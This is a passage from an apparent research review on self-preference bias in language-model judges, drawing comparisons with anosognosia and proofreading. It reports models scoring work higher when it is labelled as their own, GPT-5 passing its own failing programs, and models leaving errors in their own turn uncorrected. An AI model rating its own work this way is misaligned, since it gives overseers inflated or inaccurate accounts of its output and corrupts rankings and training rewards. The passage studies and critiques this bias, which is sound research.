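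Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how far the constraints depended on one another, and whether the story had a point worth telling. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, while the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points below the others. Differences in quality explained much of these gaps, since nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best.

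In a regression that controlled for each judge's severity and each selection's quality, judges gave their own selections an average of 0.18 extra points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, had given at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent marks. Without them, the average was 0.003 extra points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). A judge that barely distinguishes between selections can falsely appear to favour its own, because it gives its weak selections the same high marks as everything else. If other judges mark those selections lower, the difference appears as favouritism in the regression.

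Chae and colleagues also ran the analysis with all ten judges, letting the effect differ between them. The average stayed at 0.18, but its interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The effect varied greatly among judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The blind results therefore show no reliable bias shared by all the judges, though individual judges may favour or disfavour their own selections.

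For the second experiment, the researchers formed 40 pairs per judge, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge had given both selections nearly the same blind scores. It then rated each selection separately, sometimes labeled "your own selection" and sometimes attributed to "another language model". The prompts did not include model names. The table shows the average scores.

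| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, whether it was true or false. The text's true source made almost no difference. Matching the pairs on the judge's own blind scores had already removed any preference those scores contained, so the lack of a source effect is not further evidence against blind self-preference.

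All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label than under the other-label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised their scores under the self-label and lowered them under the other-label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored selections 0.30 points higher under the self-label and 0.34 points lower under the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably raised their scores under the self-label but did not lower them under the other-label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the other-label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, with a larger drop under the other-label.

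A judge might treat the label "your own" as information about quality. With no correct answer to check, a strong model could reasonably expect an unnamed model's work to be worse than its own. This could explain GPT-5.5's scores, since its selections were among the best. It does not explain the scores of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the largest gap between the two labels of any judge, 0.65 points, even though it had rated its own selections far below the others when it judged blind.

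The researchers repeated the label experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, first rewrote the proposals in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. The effect was smaller than for the story constraints, even though the scale was longer. A general bias towards one's own work cannot explain the lower feasibility scores.

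Chae and colleagues argue that their results count against familiarity as a cause of self-preference. Each model chose fairly consistently, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet blind judges did not favour their own selections on average. But they did not measure perplexity, and a model's tendency to choose a constraint is different from the probability it assigns to the constraint's wording, which someone else wrote. The blind experiment is therefore a weak test of familiarity. The label experiment is stronger, because familiarity cannot easily explain why the same text gets a different score when only the label changes.

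### Studies in which labels did little

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan the defence of computer networks on a limited budget, and then to grade the plans from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6). The researchers first removed the models' names from the plans. In a later test they put the names back but rotated them, so that each judge saw another model's plan labelled with the judge's own name. The table shows how much this changed the judge's average grade for that plan.

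| Judge | Plan shown under the judge's name | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Grok's | +0.33 |
| Claude | ChatGPT's | +0.11 |
| Gemini | Claude's | −0.26 |
| Grok | Gemini's | −0.19 |

The average change over 108 comparisons was zero, and so was each judge's median change. Malacaria and Zhang conclude that this panel may have no self-preference. However, each judge's median comes from only 27 comparisons, and each judge always saw its name on the same rival's plans. The prompt also told judges to spread their grades across the plans, and the rotated round apparently left out some deliberately weak plans that the anonymous round had included. Together, these could have lowered the grades in the rotated round and hidden a small benefit from the judge's name.

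The same judges responded strongly to a label that described quality. When the researchers labeled a deliberately poor plan the "optimal defender", its average grade rose from 1.76 to 3.44.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a second null result in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 review an earlier verdict for signs of bias and then decide again. The prompt described the verdict as either the model's own or a different external model's. They tested 500 examples of each of seven kinds of bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers with fabricated citations. The final results under the two descriptions never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

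On some of these tests Claude was right about 99% of the time, which left little room for a difference. There was more room on the fabricated citations, where Claude scored 83.8% when reviewing its "own" verdict and 83.4% when reviewing an external one. In the main version of this test, Claude had initially chosen the wrong answer in 106 cases, and its review corrected only 28 of them. The similar scores give no sign that it kept the other wrong verdicts because they were presented as its own.

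These results may differ from the story experiment's because the judges had a clearer standard. Yin and colleagues used questions with known answers, and Malacaria and Zhang told judges to consider the attack path most likely to succeed. No such standard exists for a good set of story constraints, so a label can influence the score more. Malacaria and Zhang's other results offer some support for this explanation. When their prompt no longer mentioned risk reduction, the poor plan labelled "optimal" beat the truly optimal one in 43% of cases, up from 26%, and the benefit of the label rose from 1.68 to 2.23 points.

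The wording of the labels could matter too. A judge can respond to "your own selection" without knowing its own name, but a model name works as a self-label only if the judge knows the name is its own. The models that Bai and colleagues tested seldom picked their own name from a list. A name's reputation could also sway the judge. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels, GPT-4 did favor the summaries labeled with its name in one set, but a high opinion of GPT-4 would have had the same effect.

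The null results also come from judging different things in different formats. Claude reviewed a choice between two answers with no explanation attached, so it had no extended piece of work to favour. Judges of the security plans compared several at once, while judges of the story constraints scored one selection at a time. Because the studies differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference matters. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their labels on tasks with verifiable answers, which would be the most useful next comparison.

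### The same error in two turns

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models respond differently to an error in their own reply than to the same error in the user's message. In one example, the user asked for the sum of 1 and 1. When the wrong answer, 3, was placed at the start of the model's own reply for it to continue, the model ended its turn without comment. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model corrected the mistake in a new reply.

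The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with mistakes from real model solutions. Tsui calculated what he calls the self-correction blind spot from the share of cases in which the model still reached the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the user's turn})}$$

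A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 20% of those in its own has a blind spot of 75%. A model that recovers from 4% and 1% has the same blind spot, so the measure does not show how many errors a model misses overall. Fourteen open models without step-by-step reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

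The comparison shows that the models could have corrected many of the errors they left alone. But the conditions differ in more than attribution. A wrong answer from a user calls for a response, whereas a model whose reply already contains an answer can stop there. Tsui notes that his design cannot separate the author's role from the position of the text, so he claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

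Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often some models reached the right answer after an error in their own turn.

| Model without reasoning | Accuracy | With "Wait" added | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

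Adding "Wait" does not change the error or who appears to have written it, but it makes rechecking the text a natural way to continue. Much of the blind spot therefore comes from models not starting to check. The benchmark contains only errors, so these results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Familiarity probably doesn't explain the results on the trivial questions. A model that can add 1 and 1 would almost never write that the answer is 3, so the error should have high perplexity in the model's own turn. Yet models often failed to correct such errors. Tsui did not measure perplexity, so this is an inference.

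He attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the median response contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% average is a poor guide to current models of this kind.

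Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He computed the difference between each model's average internal activity when an error was in its own turn and when the error was in the user's turn. Shifting the activity along this direction, towards the user's side, made the models correct more errors in their own turn, while a random shift of the same size generally did not. "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it must work mainly through another mechanism.

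### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from the way errors spread through a model. The matrix J<sub>t</sub> describes how a small change in the model's internal state at one token affects its state at the next, token t. Multiplying these matrices gives F<sub>T</sub>, the effect over T tokens:

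$$F_T = J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1, \qquad \kappa^{\star} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Here ρ is the spectral radius of F<sub>T</sub>, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying F<sub>T</sub> repeatedly makes every disturbance die out when ρ is below 1 and makes some grow when ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu state that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its relative effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds the threshold κ*.

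The theory assumes that each token's state equals the previous token's state plus an update. But transformers, the networks behind the models in question, add updates from layer to layer at each token and draw on earlier tokens through a separate mechanism called attention. The product F<sub>T</sub> therefore does not describe how an error travels through these models.

The proof also relies on treating a model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state and an external error as ordinary text. That difference is absent from Tsui's result, which the proof is meant to explain, because the researcher inserted both errors as text.

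Another problem is that κ*, the threshold for "Wait", is zero or negative when ρ is 1 or more, so any word with an effect would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in this range, but by their first theorem, a blind spot exists only in this range. They check "Wait" at a ρ of 0.95, where the theorem predicts no blind spot to remove. In the proof, they derive that κ must be below κ*, then reverse the inequality without a valid reason.

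They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with large blind spots, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with small ones. The reported blind spot rates are inconsistent, so these measurements do not establish that ρ predicts the blind spot in practice. They give the average blind spot without any correction as 64.5%, the same as Tsui's average for fourteen models, but the four individual rates average only 35.7%. The account therefore does not explain why models leave errors in their own turn uncorrected.

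### Errors the models really made

Tsui's main experiment used inserted errors, which most of the tested models had not written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that stating who wrote a text changes a model's ratings little. Placing the text in the model's own turn makes the ratings more favorable, especially when the model actually wrote it.

Tsui also collected mistakes in maths and factual answers that models had made and left uncorrected. When he moved these mistakes to the user's turn, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knows enough to catch but leaves in its own output. Some of these corrections may be due to the second attempt, since a model sometimes solves a problem it failed the first time.

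So at least 89% of the models' natural mistakes remained after the change of turn. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct them, or they may have reached the same wrong answer again, as the shared-error explanation predicts.

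## The comparison with patients who do not notice their paralysis

A model can leave a mistake in its own answer uncorrected even though the whole answer is in its prompt. Similarly, some patients with hemiplegia, a paralysis of one side of the body, insist after a stroke that they can move the paralysed arm. This unawareness is called anosognosia. One explanation is that the patient expects the arm to move so strongly that the expectation outweighs the sight of it lying still. If judges favour text that they can easily predict, a model might rate its own mistakes as correct for a similar reason.

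*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes a patient, CR, who always claimed that her left arm moved without problems. When examiners asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied with the result. According to Vuilleumier's *Anosognosia* (2004), the neurologist Joseph Babinski first described such cases in 1914. Most known cases follow damage to the right half of the brain. However, the 2026 editorial *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia* notes that doctors may have underestimated how often the condition follows damage to the left half, which can also impair language.

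Unawareness of paralysis takes different forms. *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou) reports that some patients deny their paralysis but stay in bed, while others admit it and still try to walk. A patient may know about a paralysed leg but not about a paralysed arm. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Vocat, Staub and colleagues, 2010), a study of 58 patients, describes the condition as typically transient and variable.

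### How an expectation can outweigh the evidence

In the Bayesian account of anosognosia, the brain combines a prior, which is what it expects, with the evidence of the senses. Each gets a weight equal to its precision, the inverse of its variance. For example, an expectation with a typical error of 1 cm has nine times the precision of a sensory reading with a typical error of 3 cm. Let P<sub>p</sub> be the precision of the prior and P<sub>s</sub> that of the evidence. The combined estimate is the value x that minimises the weighted squared distance to both:

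$$P_p\,(x-\text{prior})^2 + P_s\,(x-\text{evidence})^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{P_p\times\text{prior} + P_s\times\text{evidence}}{P_p+P_s}$$

Suppose a patient expects their arm to move 10 cm, but it does not move. If the prior has a weight of 9 and the evidence a weight of 1, the estimate is (9 × 10 + 1 × 0)/10, so the patient perceives a movement of 9 cm. If the weights were reversed, the patient would perceive a movement of 1 cm.

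People are normally right to give weight to their expectations, because the senses are noisy. Someone whose arm has moved as intended nearly every time for sixty years has good reason to expect that it will do so again. If a stroke then paralyzes the arm, that expectation is wrong, and a patient who still gives it as much weight as before will be slow to notice the paralysis.

The estimate depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also give 9 cm, so an exaggerated prior and muted evidence have the same effect. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* favours muted evidence, suggesting that the brain gives too little precision to signals that the limb is still. The review says this is not a sufficient explanation, because many people with hemiplegia know that they are paralysed. It points to additional damage around the insula, a brain region that may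 help connect a plan to move with the feeling of moving.

### Experiments with patients

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues, 2008), which tested four hemiplegic patients with anosognosia and four without. The patients believed that a realistic rubber hand was their own paralysed left hand. In the critical condition, the researchers told the patient to move the hand but kept it still. In other trials, the patient expected an experimenter to move the hand, or expected no movement. The patient then answered yes or no when asked whether the left hand had moved.

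Patients with anosognosia were more likely than the others to say that the motionless hand had moved, but only when they had intended to move it themselves. When they had expected the experimenter to move it, they could tell that it had stayed still. The hand was equally visible in both conditions, so poor vision cannot explain the difference, and neither can neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space that often accompanies anosognosia. The patients expected movement in both conditions, but only an expectation that came from their own intention outweighed what they saw.

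With only eight patients, the result is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The Mann–Whitney U of 16 is the highest possible value for two groups of four, which means that every patient with anosognosia made the error more often than every patient without it. Chance alone would produce a complete separation in that direction once in 70 times, so the reported p-value of less than 0.001 looks too low.

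The explanation also requires that patients can still plan movements of the paralysed arm. Jenkinson and two colleagues tested this in 2009 by asking people how they would grasp a handle at various angles, then comparing the answers with real grasps. Because the two hands are mirror images, the researchers could use a patient's healthy hand to infer how the paralysed one would have grasped the handle. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou report that the imagined and real grasps matched about 80% of the time in eight patients with anosognosia, and that ten hemiplegic patients without it did no better. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* also reports that patients' motor plans for the affected limb are comparable to those for the healthy one.

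Some patients may also have trouble revising beliefs that have nothing to do with movement. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, gave patients riddles with a series of clues. Patients with anosognosia had difficulty forming and adjusting their guesses, and a general weakness in reasoning or memory did not explain this. All of them found the answer once the last clue left no room for doubt. This fits the weighted average, in which strong enough evidence overcomes any prior of finite weight. The researchers conclude that poor updating contributes to anosognosia when a patient has also lost movement, bodily sensation or attention.

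Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, studied how patients update their beliefs about the paralysis itself. Eleven patients with anosognosia and fifteen with hemiplegia alone tried everyday tasks that need two hands, such as putting on gloves, and none of them could do the tasks. Each time, they rated from 0 to 10 how well they would do, tried for up to a minute, rated the attempt, and then rated again how well they would be able to do the task. They did this once with an object on their right and once with a different object on their left, the side that neglect affects after damage to the right half of the brain.

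Before trying, the patients with anosognosia rated themselves much higher than the others did. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed on both sides. The sides differed only when the patients predicted their ability again. Most stayed close to their rating of the failed attempt for the right side but raised their estimate again for the left, where only three of the eleven kept their estimate in line with the failure they had just observed.

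To see whether the weighted average could explain these new predictions, the researchers used this form of it:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prior} + \frac{P_s}{P_p+P_s}\,(\text{evidence}-\text{prior})$$

In one version, the weights came from the patients' own confidence ratings. A patient who predicted 8, rated the attempt 2 and was equally confident in both ratings should then predict 5. In the other version, the fraction was 1/(1 + ν), where ν was the patient's score on tests of neglect. On the left, patients gave higher estimates than their confidence implied (p = 0.042), and the version based on neglect scores came closer to their actual estimates (p = 0.008 for the difference).

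The better fit only modestly supports the formula. According to the paper, the neglect scale runs from 0 to 100, so a score of 9 already reduces the fraction to one tenth. For a patient with marked neglect, this version simply predicts a return to the first estimate, which could happen for many reasons. Data from eleven patients cannot distinguish between those reasons.

In these results, the problem also arises at a later stage than in the 9 cm example. In the rubber-hand experiment, an expectation seemed to change what patients thought had just happened. Most of the patients studied by Kirsch and colleagues could tell that they had failed, but did not use this knowledge in their next prediction. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since a glove still on the table after a minute is hard to overlook.

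### Lost signals, several deficits and motivation

Other explanations start from a mechanism that healthy people use to control movement. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also uses a copy of the command to predict how the movement will feel. A mechanism called a comparator then checks the prediction against the feedback. A large mismatch makes the person aware that the movement has failed. Healthy people often miss small mismatches, so Jenkinson and Fotopoulou regard anosognosia as an exaggerated form of this normal tolerance. The table shows how each account would apply to the example of the arm that should move 10 cm.

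| Account | Fault | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-weighted prior | The expectation gets too much weight | The patient perceives 9 cm, or less if the evidence gets stronger |
| Lost feedback (Frith and colleagues) | No usable signal comes from the arm | Only the expectation of 10 cm is left |
| Damaged comparator (Berti and colleagues) | Feedback may arrive, but the brain does not detect the mismatch | The expectation of 10 cm stands |
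| Missing intention (Heilman and colleagues) | The brain never plans the movement | The patient expects 0 cm, so stillness causes no mismatch |

The missing-intention account does not easily explain patients like CR, who seem to feel that they have moved, and it conflicts with the evidence that patients can plan movements. Lost feedback cannot be the whole explanation either, because the patients in the rubber-hand experiment used the sight of the hand correctly when they had not intended to move it. A damaged comparator fits that experiment as well as an over-weighted prior does. Patients who do not intend to move make no motor prediction and so rely on sight, but when they do intend to move, nothing corrects the prediction.

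Stronger evidence should gradually correct an over-weighted prior, but a broken comparator would miss the mismatch however clear the feedback was. In a 1997 study that Jenkinson and Fotopoulou review, doctors induced anosognosia in four epilepsy patients by anaesthetising one half of the brain. Three became more aware of the paralysis when they tried to move the arm, and the fourth did when also seeing the result. This suggests that the comparison had not failed completely, although unawareness caused by brief anaesthesia may differ from unawareness caused by brain damage.

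Anosognosia may require several deficits to occur together. Neglect is common in patients with anosognosia, but each condition can occur without the other. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes a two-factor theory of delusions in which one deficit produces a strange experience and another prevents the person from rejecting a bad explanation of it. The theory could explain why patients with anosognosia keep a false belief despite repeated falls and contrary advice from doctors. A momentary failure to detect a mismatch does not explain why the belief persists.

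Patients may also be motivated not to know about their paralysis. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* reports that inducing negative emotion improved patients' awareness of their paralysis, while inducing positive emotion did not. This shows that emotion affects awareness, though patients who were only protecting themselves from distress might have been expected to deny the paralysis more firmly. In another case, a patient permanently recovered full awareness after watching a video of herself failing to move. She said afterwards that she had kept hoping she could move. Her recovery could also have a simpler cause. She was no longer trying to move when she watched the video, so no intention to move competed with what she saw.

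### Proofreading one's own writing

Proofreading is a more everyday case. Writers often believe they miss errors in their own text because they know what it should say, and *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) describes a 1993 experiment that seemed to confirm this. Students wrote an essay, and the researchers added errors such as "like" for "life". Ten students then proofread their own essay, ten proofread an unfamiliar essay by someone else, and ten proofread someone else's essay after reading a correct version of it three times.

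The writers found about 70% of the errors in their own essays. Other students found about 83% in an unfamiliar essay and 90% in one they had read beforehand. In a second experiment, with twenty students per group and a two-week delay, writers did as well on their own essays as other students did on familiar ones. The original explanation was that the writers remembered what they had just written so well that they read what they expected to find.

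Burgoyne could not reproduce the effect. His first experiment closely followed the original, with 63 usable participants, 48 of whom returned a week later. In the second, he had half of 100 students study the essay for five minutes before proofreading it, to make it as familiar as possible. The table shows the share of added errors that students found.

| Condition | Own essay | Another's essay | p |
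|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, same day | 88.6% | 83.3% | 0.059 |
| First experiment, a week after writing | 84.1% | 87.7% | 0.158 |
| Second experiment, no extra study | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0.951 |
| Second experiment, five minutes' study | 82.8% | 88.8% | 0.051 |

In the four comparisons combined, people did 0.11 standard deviations worse with their own writing (95% interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better). An experiment would need about 4,300 people to detect an effect that small reliably. The result after extra study is in the expected direction, but the interaction that would show study harming writers and helping others was not significant (p = 0.194).

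Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that writers rely on expectation. On the first day, students reading their own essays made fewer fixations than those reading someone else's (661 against 777) and moved their eyes in longer jumps. Although they read less thoroughly, they found slightly more errors.

Familiarity with a text can even help people find errors in it. As Burgoyne recounts, Levy found in 1983 that people caught about 10% more misspellings in a passage, and worked faster, if they had first read a correct version several times. A later experiment by Levy's group found the same advantage for wrong words that were correctly spelled. People who know a text can spend less effort understanding it and compare each sentence with the one they remember.

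This comparison is possible because the reader remembers a correct version. A student who wrote "life" expects "life", so the added error "like" conflicts with the expectation. A language model's confident mistakes are different because the model assigns the wrong words a high probability. The typing error is more like an improbable token that the model happens to draw when sampling. That token should still be improbable when the model rereads the text, which would make the slip easier to catch if low probability affected the verdict.

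Burgoyne added errors partly because students may not know that their own mistakes are mistakes. Someone who believes a misspelling is correct will miss it in anyone's essay. This is the human form of shared error. The proofreading experiments exclude it by design, so they provide little evidence about the mistakes that matter most when a model checks its own answers.

### From patient to model

The comparison between a patient and a self-judging model depends on several links.

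| Patient with anosognosia | Model judging its own answer |
|---|---|
| Plans to move the arm | Writes the answer |
| Expects the arm to move | Assigns the wording a high probability |
| Can see and feel that the arm is still | Has the question and the answer in the prompt |
| Reports having moved | Gives the verdict that the answer is correct |
| Differs from a hemiplegic patient who knows of the paralysis | Differs from another model that rejects the same answer |

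The comparison is weakest where it likens a patient's expectation that an action will succeed to low perplexity, which means only that the wording is predictable to the model. Predictable wording can be false, so the comparison works only if a judge treats predictability as a sign that the answer is right. The familiarity results suggest that some judges do this to some extent, but the patient's case does not need this extra step.

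The two cases also differ in their evidence. A patient's motionless arm contradicts the expectation that it will move, and which of the two prevails depends on the weights they are given. When a model reads its own confident mistake, the words are close to what it expected. If the prior and the evidence are both 10, the weighted average is 10 whatever the weights, so over-weighting a prior about wording does not change the result. The judge has contrary evidence to underrate only when it compares the answer with something else, such as a calculation, a source or an image.

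Patients and judges also differ in their access to the evidence. Damage to the brain may prevent a patient from feeling the arm or attending to it, whereas a judge is given the entire text and can process it as often as the prompt requires. In most experiments on self-preference, the judge also reads its answer in a new conversation with no author named, so it is roughly in the position of the patient watching the video. That patient recovered her awareness, but GPT-5 still passed many of its own failing programs under these conditions.

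In the rubber-hand experiment, the patients' error was selective, because they overlooked the hand's stillness only when they were supposed to be moving it themselves. Familiarity is not selective in this way, since low perplexity also raises a judge's ratings of text by other authors. If familiarity explains all of a judge's self-preference, the judge lacks the distinction between self and other that is central to the patients' illusion. GPT-5's results on code look more selective, but their cause is still unclear.

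We can also be more certain that anosognosia exists than that self-preference does. An examiner can see that a paralysed arm has not moved, and can compare the patient with others who have the same paralysis but notice it. A judge's self-preference is a difference in rates, often of a few points, and it depends on which outside verdict and which other authors the researchers choose. Controlling for quality and for uncertain judges removed some of the self-preference that early studies had measured. Anosognosia also varies in severity, but a patient who claims to have clapped with a paralysed hand is clearly mistaken.

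### Which results resemble which explanation

Some findings look like the result of an over-weighted prior. When Jin and colleagues swapped medical images for similar ones, most of the mistaken verdicts stayed the same, as they might if the judge gave the evidence little weight. The likelihood bias that Ohi and colleagues measured also fits this explanation. So does Lu and colleagues' finding that judges accepted more wrong solutions when the solutions were more predictable to them.

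The test by Kumaran and colleagues on short factual answers conflicts with these results. Among Gemma's wrong answers, those with a higher probability were no more likely to pass its own check. If models missed their errors mainly because they gave too much weight to an expectation about wording, those answers should probably have passed more often.

In the self-correction blind spot, models leave errors in their own turn that they correct in a user's message. This looks more like a failure to start the comparison than a damaged comparator, which would be a more serious fault. The word "Wait" was often enough to produce a correction, so the models were able to make the comparison. The epilepsy patients who became aware of their paralysis when they tried to move are a closer parallel.

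A signal can also exist inside a network without affecting its reports. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) use the medical term in this sense, but they study quantization, which means storing a network's weights less precisely to save memory. They asked four open models, in 240 ways, whether anything was wrong with them, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights used. The models could not answer reliably, and showing them their own text did not help. Yet a simple classifier could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly from the internal activity after the first quantized layer. From the text alone, its accuracy was just under 40%, compared with 33% for guessing.

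Izawa and colleagues point out a flaw in their own analogy. The patients had a working monitoring system that was later damaged, whereas models probably never developed one. Extra training taught the models to report their precision, but not when they were quantized by methods absent from the training. These findings do not concern mistakes in an answer or favour for one's own text, so a model's ability to report its quantization does not show whether it is an impartial judge.

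In a shared error, the judge solves the problem again, reaches the same wrong result, and finds that the answer matches. It has made the comparison, but against a wrong standard, so the error resembles neither an over-weighted prior nor a lost comparison. A comparable patient would see the motionless arm clearly but have a mistaken idea of what counts as moving, and the studies of anosognosia describe no such patient.

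The effects of labels are also hard to fit into the comparison. When Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection of story constraints was their own, they scored it higher, even if another model had made it. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe patients whose answers also depended on whose ability was in question. These patients denied that they had trouble walking, but recognised the problem when the examiner asked how well he would walk in their condition. The resemblance is slight, because the story constraints had no correct answer and the judges had no failure to overlook. When models did have to accept corrections to their own faulty drafts, Guey and Bougault found no sign of extra resistance, which gives little support to a parallel with motivated denial.

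### Predictions that shared error does not make

The comparison is most useful if the prior and the evidence both concern whether an answer is correct. The prior is then the chance of correctness that a judge would assign from the wording alone, and the evidence is the result of a check. In an invented example, a wrong answer might be worded in two ways, one familiar to the judge and one unfamiliar. The prior is 0.9 for the familiar version and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one, while the check gives both a 0.2 chance of being correct.

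| Weight of prior : check | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.725 | 0.425 | 0.30 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.10 |

The gap between the judge's ratings of two wordings of the same claim is the difference between their priors, multiplied by the prior's share of the total weight. Familiar wording should therefore help a wrong answer most when the check is unreliable and least when it is decisive. Even after a check that goes against the answer, the judge should rate the familiar version slightly higher. If the preference came from shared error instead, the judge should rate both wordings the same.

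Researchers could test this by giving the judge a correct worked solution, so that it can grade without repeating the error, and asking it to grade two versions of a wrong answer. Both versions would make the same claim, but one would be much more predictable to the judge. To vary the weight of the evidence, researchers could leave steps out of the solution in some trials. If the gap between the two grades shrank as the solution became more complete, that would support the weighted average. If the gap vanished whenever the judge had the right result, shared error would be the better explanation.

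A biased prior should also lower the scores of correct answers in unfamiliar wording. If the check gives a right answer a 0.9 chance of being correct and the weights are 3 to 1, the familiar version gets 0.9 but the unfamiliar one gets only 0.6. The judge should therefore reject some right answers that it would have given itself, because the wording is unusual. Shared error would not explain these rejections, since the judge would agree with the content.

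The study by Kirsch and colleagues suggests another experiment. A model would predict its score on a set of problems, attempt them, mark its attempts against an answer key, and then predict its score on similar problems. If it lowered its prediction just after marking its work but raised it back towards the first figure a little later in the same conversation, it would resemble the patients who recognised their failure and did not learn from it. Shared error does not imply either result, because the answer key has already exposed the mistakes. To be sure that the change came from the model's beliefs about itself, the researchers would also have to give it another model's results and see whether its predictions for that model drifted back too.

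## Effects on rankings, training and hiring, and what reduces them

Self-preference has practical effects when people act on a judge's verdict, for instance to rank models, train them, approve their work or choose whom to interview.

### Rankings scored by a contestant

Many leaderboards convert pairwise verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose one contestant judges every comparison and adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of its own answers. Its rating relative to each rival then rises by this many points:

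$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,b \approx 174\,b$$

If b is 0.4, the judge wins 60% of comparisons against an equal model instead of 50%, and gains about 70 points in the ranking. Its rivals keep their order, because the judge has no answer of its own to favour when it compares two of them. Removing the judge's own entry would therefore repair the ranking. Family preference distorts the ranking more because it also raises the scores of related models. For example, Gemma 3 4B gave extra points to Gemma 3 12B on HealthBench.

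An organiser cannot guess b from how good the judge is. In the medical comparison by Ansari and colleagues, the size of a judge's bias did not correspond to the quality of its answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear link between the two among 20 models.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Training can make a bias grow. A developer who lets a model learn from its own verdicts repeats four steps:

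1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, now acting as judge, marks them.
3. Training makes answers with high marks more probable and answers with low marks less probable.
4. The updated model writes and marks the next batch.

When a model judges a batch of answers that it wrote itself, a bonus for its own authorship raises every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A preference for familiar text does change the ranking, because the model assigns higher probability to some of its own answers than to others.

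Suppose an answer's mark is its quality plus f times its log-probability, and training multiplies the answer's probability by e<sup>k × mark</sup> before rescaling. Let L be the log-odds of the model writing one answer rather than another, and Δq the first answer's advantage in quality. After one round:

$$L_{\text{new}} = (1+kf)\,L + k\,\Delta q$$

If two answers are equally good and kf is 0.5, an answer that starts with 60% of the probability rises to 65%, 71%, 80%, 89% and 96% over five rounds. The log-odds of an answer that is worse by d also grow whenever fL is greater than d, so a mistake that is common enough at the start becomes more common.

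These numbers are only an illustration. Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which would slow or stop the growth. Errors that the judge shares with the model do harm even without this growth, because the judge approves the same wrong answer in every round and training never removes it. On tasks that a program or an answer key can score, using that score as the reward avoids both problems.

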